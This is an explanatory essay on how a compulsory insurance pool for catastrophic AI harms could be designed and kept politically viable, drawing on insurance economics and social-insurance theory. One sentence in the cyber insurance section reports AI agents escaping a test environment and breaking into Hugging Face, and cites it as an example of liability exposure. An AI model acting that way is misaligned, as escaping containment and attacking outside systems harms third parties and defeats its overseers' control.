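# How a compulsory insurance pool for catastrophic AI harms could keep political support

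## What a compulsory catastrophe pool is and why one is proposed for AI

A compulsory catastrophe pool is a fund or jointly owned insurer that the law requires named firms to join. Members pay contributions, and if one of them causes a disaster that meets the law's definition, the pool compensates the people harmed, up to a set limit. US law already makes the operators of nuclear power plants share the cost of one another's accidents in roughly this way. Several writers now want something similar for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

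The case for making the pool compulsory rests on two claims. The first is that private insurers will not sell these developers enough cover against a catastrophe. The second is that developers without cover could not pay their victims, and so have too little reason to be careful. Both claims look mostly right, though the second needs some qualification for the richest developers.

### Some insurance terms

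Liability insurance pays what a business owes to other people, such as a customer who breaks a hip on a bakery's wet floor. The premium is what the bakery pays each year for that protection, say $2,000. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $1 million and a court awards the customer $1.4 million, the bakery must pay the remaining $400,000.

Suppose a mill ships contaminated flour to 500 bakeries, all covered by one insurer. Insurers protect themselves against many claims at once with reinsurance, which is insurance they buy from other insurers. The bakers might also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, who keep any surplus and bear any shortfall. A supermarket chain with 900 in-store bakeries could instead create a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive helps the chain set money aside, but the risk stays within the group.

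In a pool, several firms or insurers pay into one fund and share losses by a formula. For example, every bakery in a town might contribute to a fund that pays out when one of them causes food poisoning. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what insurers or the pool can bear. If contaminated flour caused a mass poisoning that exhausted the bakeries' fund, the government would pay the remaining claims.

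### Rare losses that arrive together

Ordinary insurance works because most misfortunes are frequent and unrelated. An insurer of 10,000 houses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a year, expects ten fires and will almost never see more than twenty. If rebuilding a house costs $300,000, ten fires cost $3 million, and each household's share is $300 plus the insurer's expenses. The insurer has good evidence for that price from past fires.

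The losses from the contaminated flour are correlated, meaning that they tend to strike many insured parties at once because they share a cause. Adding customers then eventually stops helping. Suppose each of *n* customers has losses with standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they vary), and any two customers' losses have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows if ρ is zero, but if ρ is above zero, it never falls below σ√ρ, however many customers there are.

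A further difficulty with frontier AI is that *n* is tiny. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $50 billion of harm. (These numbers are invented; nobody knows the real ones.) The average cost is $500 million a year for each developer, or $2.5 billion for all five. If their risks are independent, the insurer pays nothing in about 95 years out of 100, and a single loss uses up twenty years of premiums. If instead all five depend on the same flawed component and can only fail together, the average cost is still $2.5 billion a year, but the insurer has to pay $250 billion about once a century. Because that loss could come as early as the third year, an insurer that means to honour its policies has to hold capital close to the whole loss from the start. The investors who supply that capital want a return every year, which pushes the premium well above the average cost.

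Many AI systems share language models, training data, cloud infrastructure and data centres, according to Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer cited in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). A hurricane damages a limited area, so an insurer can limit how many houses it covers along one coast. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out that a flaw in a widely used model has no such boundary and can cause losses across industries and countries, according to Insurance Business' article on its white paper, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

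AI losses can be correlated in two ways. When a model fails, all the businesses that use it may have claims against its developer. For the pool, this is one enormous loss caused by one member. Developers' failures can also be correlated through shared suppliers or methods, which could bring several such losses in the same year.

Insurers also have no loss history to price from. Allianz puts the AI-related cases it is tracking at perhaps $100 million for the whole insurance industry, which is very little. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues AI harms, counted 179 incidents for 2023 and 453 for 2025, according to IT-Online. But Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, warns against treating such counts as actuarial estimates, since they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. According to his study, as summarised in Homeland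 Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the hardest risks to insure include extreme scenarios with little data and failures across many organisations.

Most of the incidents on record also differ from the catastrophes a pool would cover. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, and the title suggests that much of the harm so far has involved deepfakes and copyright. An insurer could use those cases to price copyright cover, but would learn almost nothing from them about the chance that a model helps someone shut down a power grid. More years of data may not fix this, because the models keep changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, makes that point about actuarial modelling in general.

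### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award against it. Its victims then go partly unpaid, and the firm has less reason to be careful because it cannot lose more than it owns.

Suppose a developer has $130 billion and could cause a $500 billion catastrophe. A safety measure would cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The measure is worth $5 billion a year to the public in avoided harm, but only $1.3 billion to the developer, because the developer can't lose more than the $130 billion it has. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, a developer that considers only its own money will decline it, even though the benefit to the public is more than twice the cost.

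The $130 billion is close to what Anthropic held on June 30, 2026, which was $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the share-offering prospectus cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A developer that rich is not judgment-proof against most lawsuits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, very large for a copyright case, comes to about 1% of that sum. But Anthropic would be less able to pay for a catastrophe than its cash suggests. It has also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, so victims might have to compete with other creditors. Its shares may be worth far more than its cash, but their price would presumably collapse just when the company most needed to sell some. Smaller developers have far fewer assets.

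Compulsory insurance is a standard remedy when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. An insurer that may have to pay for that harm has a reason to charge a developer for extra risk, inspect its precautions and refuse to cover it if it is reckless. But an insured firm may take less care because someone else bears its losses, which economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats the outcome as depending on which effect is stronger. He expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers have little reason to punish a firm for risks that fall on strangers, though they punish a maker of bad products whether or not it is insured.

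Trout concludes that the best arrangement for frontier AI would be a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only. He doubts that one will form without a legal mandate, and he would bar captives that insure only their parent, because the money behind a captive is lost if the parent fails. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in this market, though he states that it did not fund the research. His argument also depends on insurers being able to judge a developer's precautions, which is a lot to assume for a risk this new.

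### Cover on sale in late 2026

Insurers sell AI cover only in small amounts. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. In the same report, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could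 be too big*, notes that the company's insurance did not fully pay for it.

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. In passages quoted in a National Law Review article, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all".

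Anthropic gave no estimate of how much insurance cover exists, so its warning should not count as a measurement. Companies going public also commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But the warning matches what brokers report, and brokers earn their living by finding cover. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for model providers. He said insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

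Meanwhile insurers are preparing to withdraw some of the cover that businesses already have. Most companies carry a commercial general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data firm Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of them:

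| Form | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not add it to any policy. American International Group, for example, adopts the standard forms automatically, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. But with the filings in place, insurers could quickly withdraw general liability cover for generative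 AI harms, and a large AI loss would be an obvious occasion to do so.

Cyber insurance would not fill the gap. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that few insurers have put AI exclusions into cyber policies, so the victim of a hacking AI agent may well have a valid claim on its own policy. Its example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But the firm that ran the agent is in a worse position, because its cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on outsiders. Cyber policies also usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. If an insurer adds the broadest of the new AI exclusions to a company's general liability policy, the company could have no cover under either policy for an AI failure that injures people.

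Most policies do not currently mention AI, and Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk sits in policies that neither include nor exclude it. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings by the US research institute RAND, identifies five mechanisms through which AI could produce accumulation losses, where one cause leads to claims under many policies at once, across different types of insurance. For example, a faulty model in hospital software could lead to malpractice claims, product liability claims and shareholder suits in the same month, and one insurer might have sold all three kinds of policy. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, takes the insurers' silence to be RAND's central finding. That silence suits policyholders until the first large claim, but insurers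 that have not noticed a risk have not charged for it.

The private market may solve some of this over time. Cyber insurance also began with silent cover and went through a period of exclusions before insurers offered dedicated policies, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says it took roughly 20 years to mature. New AI policies are already appearing. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell one from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, but it is for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. Such policies could make routine AI losses insurable within a few years and still leave a catastrophe, and the developer that caused it, without cover.

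### A few payers and no visible beneficiaries

A compulsory pool would provide the missing cover by law, but it would also create a political problem that purely financial arguments tend to omit. In the invented example above, each of five developers pays $500 million a year. Each developer's executives see this sum in the accounts every quarter, so they know exactly what they would gain from abolishing the pool, and five companies can easily organise a lobbying campaign.

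The people on the other side, whom the pool would compensate, do not know who they are, and if no catastrophe happens there will never be any. Under the example's assumptions, the chance of twenty years without a single payment is more than one in three if the developers' risks are independent, and more than four in five if they all fail together. By then the members would have paid in $50 billion, and an opponent could truthfully tell a legislature that the money had never helped anyone. That would not show the pool was pointless, because twenty years without a payment are quite likely even if the pool is worth its full cost.

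## Working out who gains and who loses

Whether a member gains from a compulsory pool depends on which payoff one counts. The member paid for protection against losses that might have happened, but its accounts leave those losses out.

### Annual, ex ante and lifetime payoffs

Suppose a member contributes *c* dollars a year and has a yearly chance *p* of causing a covered loss of *L* dollars. Assume for now that, without a pool, a court would make the member pay all of *L*.

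- The annual payoff is what the pool pays on the member's behalf in one particular year, minus the contribution. That is −*c* in a year without a loss and *L* − *c* in a year when the member causes one.
- The ex ante payoff is what membership is worth before anyone knows who will cause or suffer a loss. For one year it is *pL* + *r* − *c*, where *pL* is the expected loss and *r* is whatever extra the member would pay to be rid of the uncertainty.
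- The lifetime payoff is the total of the annual payoffs over all the years under the scheme. A member that stays for *T* years and causes *k* losses ends up with *kL* − *Tc*, ignoring interest.

Suppose five developers each have a 0.4% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss, so each one's expected losses are $40 million a year. Their risks are independent, and *r* is zero. The pool collects $200 million a year, which matches their combined expected losses, and sets each developer's share in proportion to its revenue. One loss would use up fifty years of contributions, so the example also assumes that the pool can borrow or has a backstop.

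| Developer | Yearly contribution ($m) | Yearly ex ante payoff ($m) | Payoff after 20 years if it causes no loss ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | −40 | −1,600 |
| B | 60 | −20 | −1,200 |
| C | 30 | +10 | −600 |
| D | 20 | +20 | −400 |
| E | 10 | +30 | −200 |

Developer C pays $30 million a year for cover worth $40 million, which is a good deal. But in 249 years out of 250, it pays the $30 million and gets nothing back. C has about a 92% chance (0.996²⁰) of going twenty years without causing a loss, in which case it will have paid $600 million and received nothing. The chance that none of the five developers causes a loss over the same period is about 67%.

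The pool looks like a tax on all five in a usual year, so opponents who call it a tax are describing that year correctly. Ex ante, it is cheap insurance for C, D and E, so supporters who call it insurance are right at least about those three. Only A and B pay more than their cover is worth, and the extra $60 million a year they pay is a cross-subsidy to the others.

### Why a longer count helps pensions more than catastrophe cover

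Defenders of ordinary welfare programmes usually answer complaints about the annual payoff by counting gains and losses over a whole life. Levell, Roantree and Shaw (2015), in *Redistribution from a Lifetime Perspective*, simulated the lives of British people born between 1945 and 1954 and applied the UK's taxes and benefits to them. The system cut the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, by 31% when income was measured over a single year, but by only 15% when it was measured over adult life. More than half of the redistribution was effectively between periods of one person's life, such as from age 45 to age 70.

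State pensions are the clearest case, reducing inequality by 20% in a single year but by only 4% over a lifetime, because most people eventually become pensioners. Other benefits also reach more people over a lifetime than in any one year. People in the richest tenth by lifetime income spend almost a fifth of their lives entitled to one of the main means-tested benefits. People in the poorest tenth by lifetime income spend only 22% of their lives in the bottom tenth by annual income.

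But most people are still net payers when taxes and benefits are counted over a lifetime. Levell and colleagues found that 36% of people receive more in benefits than they pay in tax in a given year, but only 7% do over their whole adult lives. These figures leave out the value of schools, hospitals and other public services, which taxes also pay for. Redistribution between people looks smaller over a lifetime because many payments and receipts cancel out, which can happen even if nearly everyone remains a net payer.

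Who appears to gain or lose also depends on the period over which money is counted. *The case for taking a life-cycle perspective*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, found that the share of redistribution that occurs within one person's life passes 10% only after 15 years. It also found that the benefit reforms of 1999 to 2002 looked better targeted at the poor in the long run than in a single year, with the bottom tenth's share of the money rising from 21.7% to 25.0%. In another study from the institute, Levell and colleagues found the same reforms much less well targeted over whole lives than in a single year. The two results apparently differ because the studies counted over different periods.

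Counting gains and losses over a longer period hardly helps the case for a catastrophe pool. Nearly everyone who pays for pensions grows old, but a developer in the example would wait 250 years on average for its own loss. Over any period that a company or a legislator cares about, most members will pay in more than they get back, and the gap will grow each year. Levell and colleagues also deliberately took people's realised circumstances as given, so their figures leave out the value of being insured against things that did not happen. That value is most of what a catastrophe pool provides, so its defenders have to rely on the ex ante payoff.

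Pensions have another advantage that the pool lacks, because middle-aged voters can weigh the full benefit against only the contributions they have yet to make. Galasso and Profeta (2002), in their survey of the theory, *The political economy of social security*, trace this to a 1975 argument by the economist Edgar Browning. Suppose workers pay $1 when young and $1 in middle age, and receive $2 when old. The return over a whole life is zero. But a middle-aged worker can't recover the first dollar, so the choice is whether to pay $1 more and receive $2. Galasso's estimates for several US presidential elections support this. For a median voter aged 44, social security almost always had a higher return than other investments.

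A pool member never reaches that stage. If its risk stays the same, its future cover is worth no more after twenty years of contributions than it was on the first day. Developer A's expected loss from membership would remain $40 million a year for as long as it stayed in the pool. Galasso and Profeta add that young workers who doubt a pension scheme will last see only a cost. A developer that expects the pool to be abolished would reason the same way.

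### Agreeing before anyone knows their luck

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a philosophical precursor to the ex ante payoff. In this thought experiment, people choose the rules of society without knowing what place they will have in it. Because they might turn out rich or poor, they have a selfish reason to want some redistribution. In 1980 the economist Hal Varian applied this idea to taxes. According to *Social insurance and the optimum piecewise linear income tax* (Strawczynski, 1998), Varian showed that an income tax acts as social insurance when differences in income come from luck rather than from skills the government cannot observe.

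In a large population where everyone has an even chance of earning $20,000 or $100,000, the average income is $60,000. If the government takes half of all incomes and shares the money equally, everyone ends up with either $40,000 or $80,000. The average is unchanged, so anyone who dislikes risk would vote for the tax in advance. Once incomes are known, the high earners would each be $20,000 better off without it. In lecture notes, Angeletos (2013) makes the same point about redistribution in general, that it may be desirable in advance even if it is politically complicated afterwards.

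Varian's argument depends on private insurance being unavailable. *A Note on Taxation as Social Insurance for Uncertain Labor Income* objects that Varian and others attribute its absence mainly to moral hazard, which government insurance does not cure. The objection applies only partly to an AI pool. Much of the missing cover is unavailable because losses are huge and correlated, and a government that can compel membership and borrow cheaply can help with that. It would still have to deal with members who take less care because they are insured.

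Private insurance can also be unavailable because people can't buy it early enough. *Social Insurance, Incentives, and Risk Taking* treats redistributive taxes as insurance that parents would choose for their children. By the time the children are old enough to sign a contract, much of their luck is already known, and no insurer will cover a risk that has already turned out badly. By the paper's estimate, 85% of social insurance covers risks that nobody could have insured privately. A catastrophe pool could have a similar advantage if lawmakers set it up before anyone knows which developers' models are dangerous.

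### When members learn their own risk

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) explains why timing matters so much. In its model, people own claims to corn that pay out under different conditions, such as good or bad weather. If everyone learns next year's weather before trading begins, those with the wrong claims become poor immediately and can no longer protect themselves. People who dislike risk would therefore pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, and it also applies to insurance.

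Suppose evaluators discover that developers A to D are harmless and that E alone has a 2% yearly chance of causing the $10 billion loss. The industry's expected loss is still $200 million a year. But A to D now have nothing to insure and want to leave, while E would need cover costing $200 million a year, twenty times its contribution. Before the discovery, all five would have been glad to join if they disliked risk and had equal shares to pay.

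A pool should not discourage safety testing, because the results can help prevent catastrophes. Hirshleifer's result holds in full only when nobody can use the information to produce something better, and he noted that the benefit of better decisions must be weighed against the added risk. If E can use the test results to halve its chance of a catastrophe, the public avoids $100 million of expected harm a year, along with any harm that money cannot repair.

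Hirshleifer's analysis also suggests a way to have both the tests and the pool. Once people have made the trades they want, later news no longer threatens them, so they have no reason to resist it. Developers could likewise join the pool first and take the tests afterwards. This works only if members with good results can't then leave, which is another reason to make membership compulsory.

In practice the developers already know something about their own models, or think they do. Hirshleifer pointed out that when people disagree about the chances, each person acts as if better informed than the others. In his example, several racehorse owners are each convinced that their own horse is the fastest. AI developers may feel the same about their safety work. If each of the five believed that its own yearly chance was 0.2%, half the true figure, C would expect to lose $10 million a year from membership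 and D would expect only to break even. They might still all agree that the industry as a whole was dangerous.

### Voting once people know where they stand

Most political models of social insurance start where the veil of ignorance ends, with voters who know their own incomes and risks. De Donder and Hindriks (2003), in *Policy-oriented parties and the choice between social and private insurance*, study a scheme that charges people by income and ignores their risk. It moves money from rich to poor and from low-risk to high-risk people, so support falls with income and rises with risk. Leaving aside risk aversion and the costs of taxation, a voter gains if

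own income ÷ average income < own risk ÷ average risk.

A pool that charges by revenue works the same way. Developer A has twice the average revenue but only average risk, so by this reasoning it should oppose the pool. Developer B, with one and a half times the average revenue, should oppose it too.

Support also depends on who receives the money. In *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, Moene and Wallerstein (2001) argue that more inequality raises support for welfare spending when benefits go to people with jobs but, if voters are risk-averse enough, lowers it when benefits go to people without earnings. Their model has wage earners who might lose their jobs, a richer minority whose jobs are safe, and people who never work. If the wage earners' incomes fall while the average stays the same, they gain more from redistribution but want to spend less on insurance. The first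 effect is stronger when benefits go to people with jobs, and the second is stronger when benefits go to people without earnings. The conventional view that inequality increases support considers only the first effect, in which the typical voter earns less than the average and would gain more from redistribution.

The model also gives a weight to how much an employed voter cares about the jobless. Let λ be the yearly rate at which workers lose their jobs, μ the rate at which the jobless find new ones, and *r* the rate at which voters discount the future. The weight on life without a job is then

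λ ÷ (λ + μ + *r*).

If λ is 0.1, μ is 1 and *r* is 0.05, the weight is about 9%. If λ were 0.004, making job loss as rare as a catastrophe is for each of the five developers, the weight would be about 0.4%. Voters can also care about the jobless out of altruism, which has the same effect in the model as a lower *r*.

Moene and Wallerstein tested the argument on 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995. Spending on insurance against lost income, which includes sickness, disability and unemployment benefits but not pensions, averaged 10% of national income. As they predicted, it was lower where earnings were more unequal. The sample is small and the countries differ in many other ways, but the finding goes against the conventional view. The argument implies that a pool's members have little selfish reason to support benefits they are very unlikely to need.

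### A scheme designed to survive a vote

Casamatta, Cremer and Pestieau (2000), in *Political sustainability and the design of social insurance*, argue that a designer who expects a vote should sometimes give up some redistribution to win it, even if the designer cares only about the poor. The algebra and numbers below come from an earlier version of the article, *On the political sustainability of redistributive social insurance systems* (1997).

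Their model has two stages. In the constitutional stage, people choose the type of social insurance from behind a veil of ignorance. They might try to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, as Rawls proposed, or to maximise total welfare, as utilitarians would. In the voting stage, everyone knows their own income and the majority chooses the tax rate.

There are three income groups of equal size. Everyone has an even chance of earning their normal income or of being unable to earn at all. The scheme takes a share *t* of people's earnings, and pays each person who cannot work a benefit of

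*b* = *t*[(1 − α)*w̄* + α*w*],

where *w* is the person's own normal income and *w̄* is the average. The number α is the Bismarckian factor, a reference to the German chancellor whose insurance laws linked benefits to contributions. If α is 0, everyone gets the same benefit. If α is 1, benefits are proportional to what each person paid in, and nothing moves from rich to poor. For each dollar of contributions, a person can expect to get back

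(1 − α)*w̄*/*w* + α.

Suppose the poor, middle and rich groups have incomes of 5, 14 and 15, for an average of 11.33. With flat benefits, the poor group gets back $2.27 for each dollar of tax and the middle group only 81 cents. A designer who could set the tax rate directly would choose flat benefits. But voters choose the rate, and some of them can buy private insurance instead. If private insurers return 90 cents on the dollar, the middle and rich groups both prefer private cover, and together they have the majority needed to set the tax rate at zero.

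To keep the middle group's support, the designer has to raise α to 0.475, where social insurance also returns 90 cents per dollar to that group. The poor then get back about $1.67 per dollar instead of $2.27, but the scheme has enough support to exist. This illustrates the first of the article's three results, that it may be best to choose a less redistributive system than one would otherwise want so that voters support enough cover.

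The second result is that private insurance can help the poor even if only the rich buy it. When the law bans private insurance, the middle group decides the tax rate and sets it higher than the poor would like. If the law allows it, the rich rely on it and vote for a tax rate of zero, while the middle group still wants a high rate. The rate the poor prefer lies between these two, so it wins.

Third, the case for banning private insurance can become stronger as private insurance improves. If private insurers return 95 cents on the dollar instead of 90, the designer has to give up much more redistribution to keep the middle group. The table gives the outcomes when the designer cares only about the poorest group. Utilities closer to zero are better.

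| | Private insurance banned | Insurers return 90 cents | Insurers return 95 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bismarckian factor α | 0.261 | 0.475 | 0.737 |
| Tax rate chosen by voters | 53.2% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| Utility of the poorest group | −0.102 | −0.085 | −0.114 |

These outcomes depend on the middle group earning more than the average. In most countries the median income is below the average. With incomes of 5, 6 and 15, for example, a designer who cares only about the poorest would choose flat benefits and would never ban private insurance. Casamatta and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that poor people vote less and face higher risks, so the deciding voter may act like someone with an above-average income. That is plausible, but the model still shows what can happen rather than what usually happens.

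Developers A and B correspond to the middle group in the model. For each dollar they contribute, A gets expected cover worth 50 cents and B gets 67 cents. Insurers do not sell $10 billion of cover in late 2026, but A can use its own assets as a substitute. A pool that charged A and B closer to their expected losses would redistribute less and face less opposition. If insurers began to sell such cover for under $80 million a year, A would have a new reason to want to leave the pool.

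The voting part of the model fits the pool less well. Developers influence legislators through money and expertise, so C, D and E cannot outvote A and B by three to two. A and B pay 70% of the contributions and probably have more than their share of the lobbyists.

### Most of the net gain goes to outsiders

In social insurance, the people who pay may also need the benefits. A worker who pays for unemployment insurance may lose a job next year. This overlap disappears if benefits go only to the very poor and the median voter has almost no chance of becoming one of them. A self-interested median voter then prefers to cut the benefits to zero, according to a paper by Moene and Wallerstein cited by Casamatta and colleagues.

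The pool comes close to that case because all of its compensation goes to people outside the membership. A member benefits only when the pool pays a bill the member would otherwise have paid, so a member with few assets benefits little. If the member's assets are *W*, its expected saving is *p* times the smaller of *L* and *W*.

Suppose D has $5 billion in assets and E has $1 billion, while A, B and C could each pay the full $10 billion. D's expected saving falls from $40 million a year to $20 million, which equals its contribution. E's falls to $4 million, less than the $10 million it contributes. The combined $56 million reduction in their savings is a gain to victims, who would otherwise have gone partly unpaid. Some of it may instead be a gain to taxpayers, if the government would have compensated those victims without the pool.

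The last column of the table adds the assumption that victims would win in court only half the time, while the pool pays for every covered loss. Victims could lose because it may be hard to prove that a particular model caused a disaster, or that its developer was at fault.

| Yearly ex ante payoff ($m) | Every member could pay in full | D and E have limited assets | Limited assets, and victims win half their cases |
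| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −40 | −40 | −60 |
| B | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| C | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| D | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| E | +30 | −6 | −8 |
| Victims | 0 | +56 | +128 |

If every member could pay in full, three of the five would gain from the pool. If D and E have limited assets, only C gains, and victims receive $56 million of the $66 million in net gains. E changes from the biggest winner to a loser, because even without the pool it would not have paid the $9 billion in damages beyond its assets. If victims also lose half their cases, all five developers lose from membership, even when judged before any catastrophe occurs.

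So the analogy with social insurance fails for the members, at least when their assets are limited or their liability is uncertain. It works better for citizens, because someone who doesn't know whether an AI disaster will hit their own town has the same reason to want compensation in place as Varian's worker has to want an income tax. That is a good reason for a government to create the pool, but it doesn't give the members a reason to like it. The citizens' gain is also hard to notice, because $56 million a year is about 16 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

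The members' losses do not show that the pool is unfair, because without it D and E would impose part of the cost of their risks on strangers for free. But a designer should not expect firms to welcome a scheme that ends this.

### What the largest member would have to believe

Developer A pays $80 million a year and saves $40 million in expected damages. For membership to pay, A has to find another $40 million of value in it each year. Any one of the following beliefs would be enough:

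- A's own yearly chance of causing the loss is 0.8% rather than 0.4%.
- Certainty is worth so much that A would pay twice its expected loss for cover.
- The law that creates the pool also caps A's liability at $10 billion, and without the cap the average bill for a catastrophe caused by A would be $20 billion.
- Whenever a rival causes a catastrophe, the existence of the pool saves A $2.5 billion.

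The leading developers are rich enough that paying double for certainty makes little sense. Anthropic held about $130 billion in cash in mid-2026, so it could have paid a $10 billion loss directly, and its shareholders can spread their risk by owning other companies. Paying double would make more sense for a developer whose lenders or customers might leave after a large claim.

Legal certainty could be worth more. A developer with a known maximum liability can borrow more easily and sign contracts without negotiating over liability for disasters. A single claims process might also spare it years of lawsuits in many courts. But someone else would have to bear any losses above the cap. If the victims bore them, the developer would gain partly at the expense of the people the pool was meant to protect.

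Protection from a rival's accident is perhaps the most promising reason. The other four developers have a combined chance of about 1.6% a year of causing a catastrophe, four times A's. After a catastrophe, frightened customers might leave every developer, and a legislature might shut down the whole industry. Prompt compensation could soften that reaction. The $2.5 billion that A would need to save is about eighteen days of sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, so even a short suspension could cost more. But it is only a guess that compensation would shorten a suspension, since a government might care much more about preventing the next accident than about who paid for the last one. A would also get this protection if the pool covered only its four rivals, so it would prefer that the pool exist but that it not have to join.

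If A also put its own risk at 0.5%, that would be worth an extra $10 million a year, and the pool would then need to save it about $1.9 billion per rival accident. But A is unlikely to mention its own risk in public, because saying it was more dangerous than its rivals would attract regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. Its lobbyists would find it much easier to talk about legal certainty and competitors' carelessness.

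## Deciding who must join and what the pool covers

Developer A, from the earlier example, would like its four rivals to join a pool while it stays out. Other developers would have their own reasons not to join, so a voluntary pool would probably have few members or none.

### Why a voluntary pool would empty

Suppose a pool charges five developers the same amount although their risks differ. A catastrophe costs $10 billion and the developers' expected losses total $200 million a year, so each pays $40 million. Developer D has only $5 billion in assets, and developer E has only $1 billion.

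| Developer | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected loss ($m a year) | What cover saves the developer ($m a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.2% | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0.4% | 40 | 40 |
| D | 0.6% | 60 | 30 |
| E | 0.7% | 70 | 7 |

Based on expected losses alone, A and B pay more than their cover is worth, so they leave. The other three must then pay about $57 million each, which is too much for C. Once C leaves, D and E must pay $65 million each, so D leaves too. Economists call this adverse selection. When an insurer charges everyone the same price, it keeps the customers most likely to claim.

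E would then be alone in the pool, paying $70 million a year for cover that saves it only $7 million, because it could never lose more than the $1 billion it has, so E would leave too. If the pool charged each developer for its own risk, A, B and C would break even and might stay, but D and E, the two most dangerous, would still have no financial reason to join.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds a psychological reason for compulsion. He argues that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. These developers would see an accurately priced policy as a bad deal. His argument is theoretical and he does not measure what developers believe, but it is plausible in an industry where cautious developers lose market share.

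According to Lawfare, a site about law and national security, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. But forum members do not have to pay for a rival's disaster, as they would in an insurance pool. One absentee would matter much more in a pool, because it would benefit from the added safety without helping to pay for it.

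Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a private mutual owned by nuclear utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. Utilities comply because they need the mutual's insurance. AI developers raise tens of billions of dollars without catastrophe cover, so a private mutual would have little power to compel them.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

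The economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A charitable person wants a needy neighbour to work, but would rather support the neighbour in idleness than let them go hungry. The neighbour knows this, so they have less reason to work. The charitable person could threaten to withhold help, but the neighbour has no reason to believe the threat.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse relief to the victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry fail. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, a new US law gave the airlines $5 billion in aid and offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and created a fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families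 of the dead. Nobody had collected money from the airlines in advance for any of this.

If people expect the government to pay, they have less reason to insist that developers insure themselves. A developer that thinks it is too important to fail may also take less care. Under a compulsory pool, the government can still help after a catastrophe, but developers must contribute in advance to the cost of that help. In the table above, D and E would leave an average of $93 million a year in damages unpaid. If taxpayers would otherwise have covered that sum, the pool saves them the full amount.

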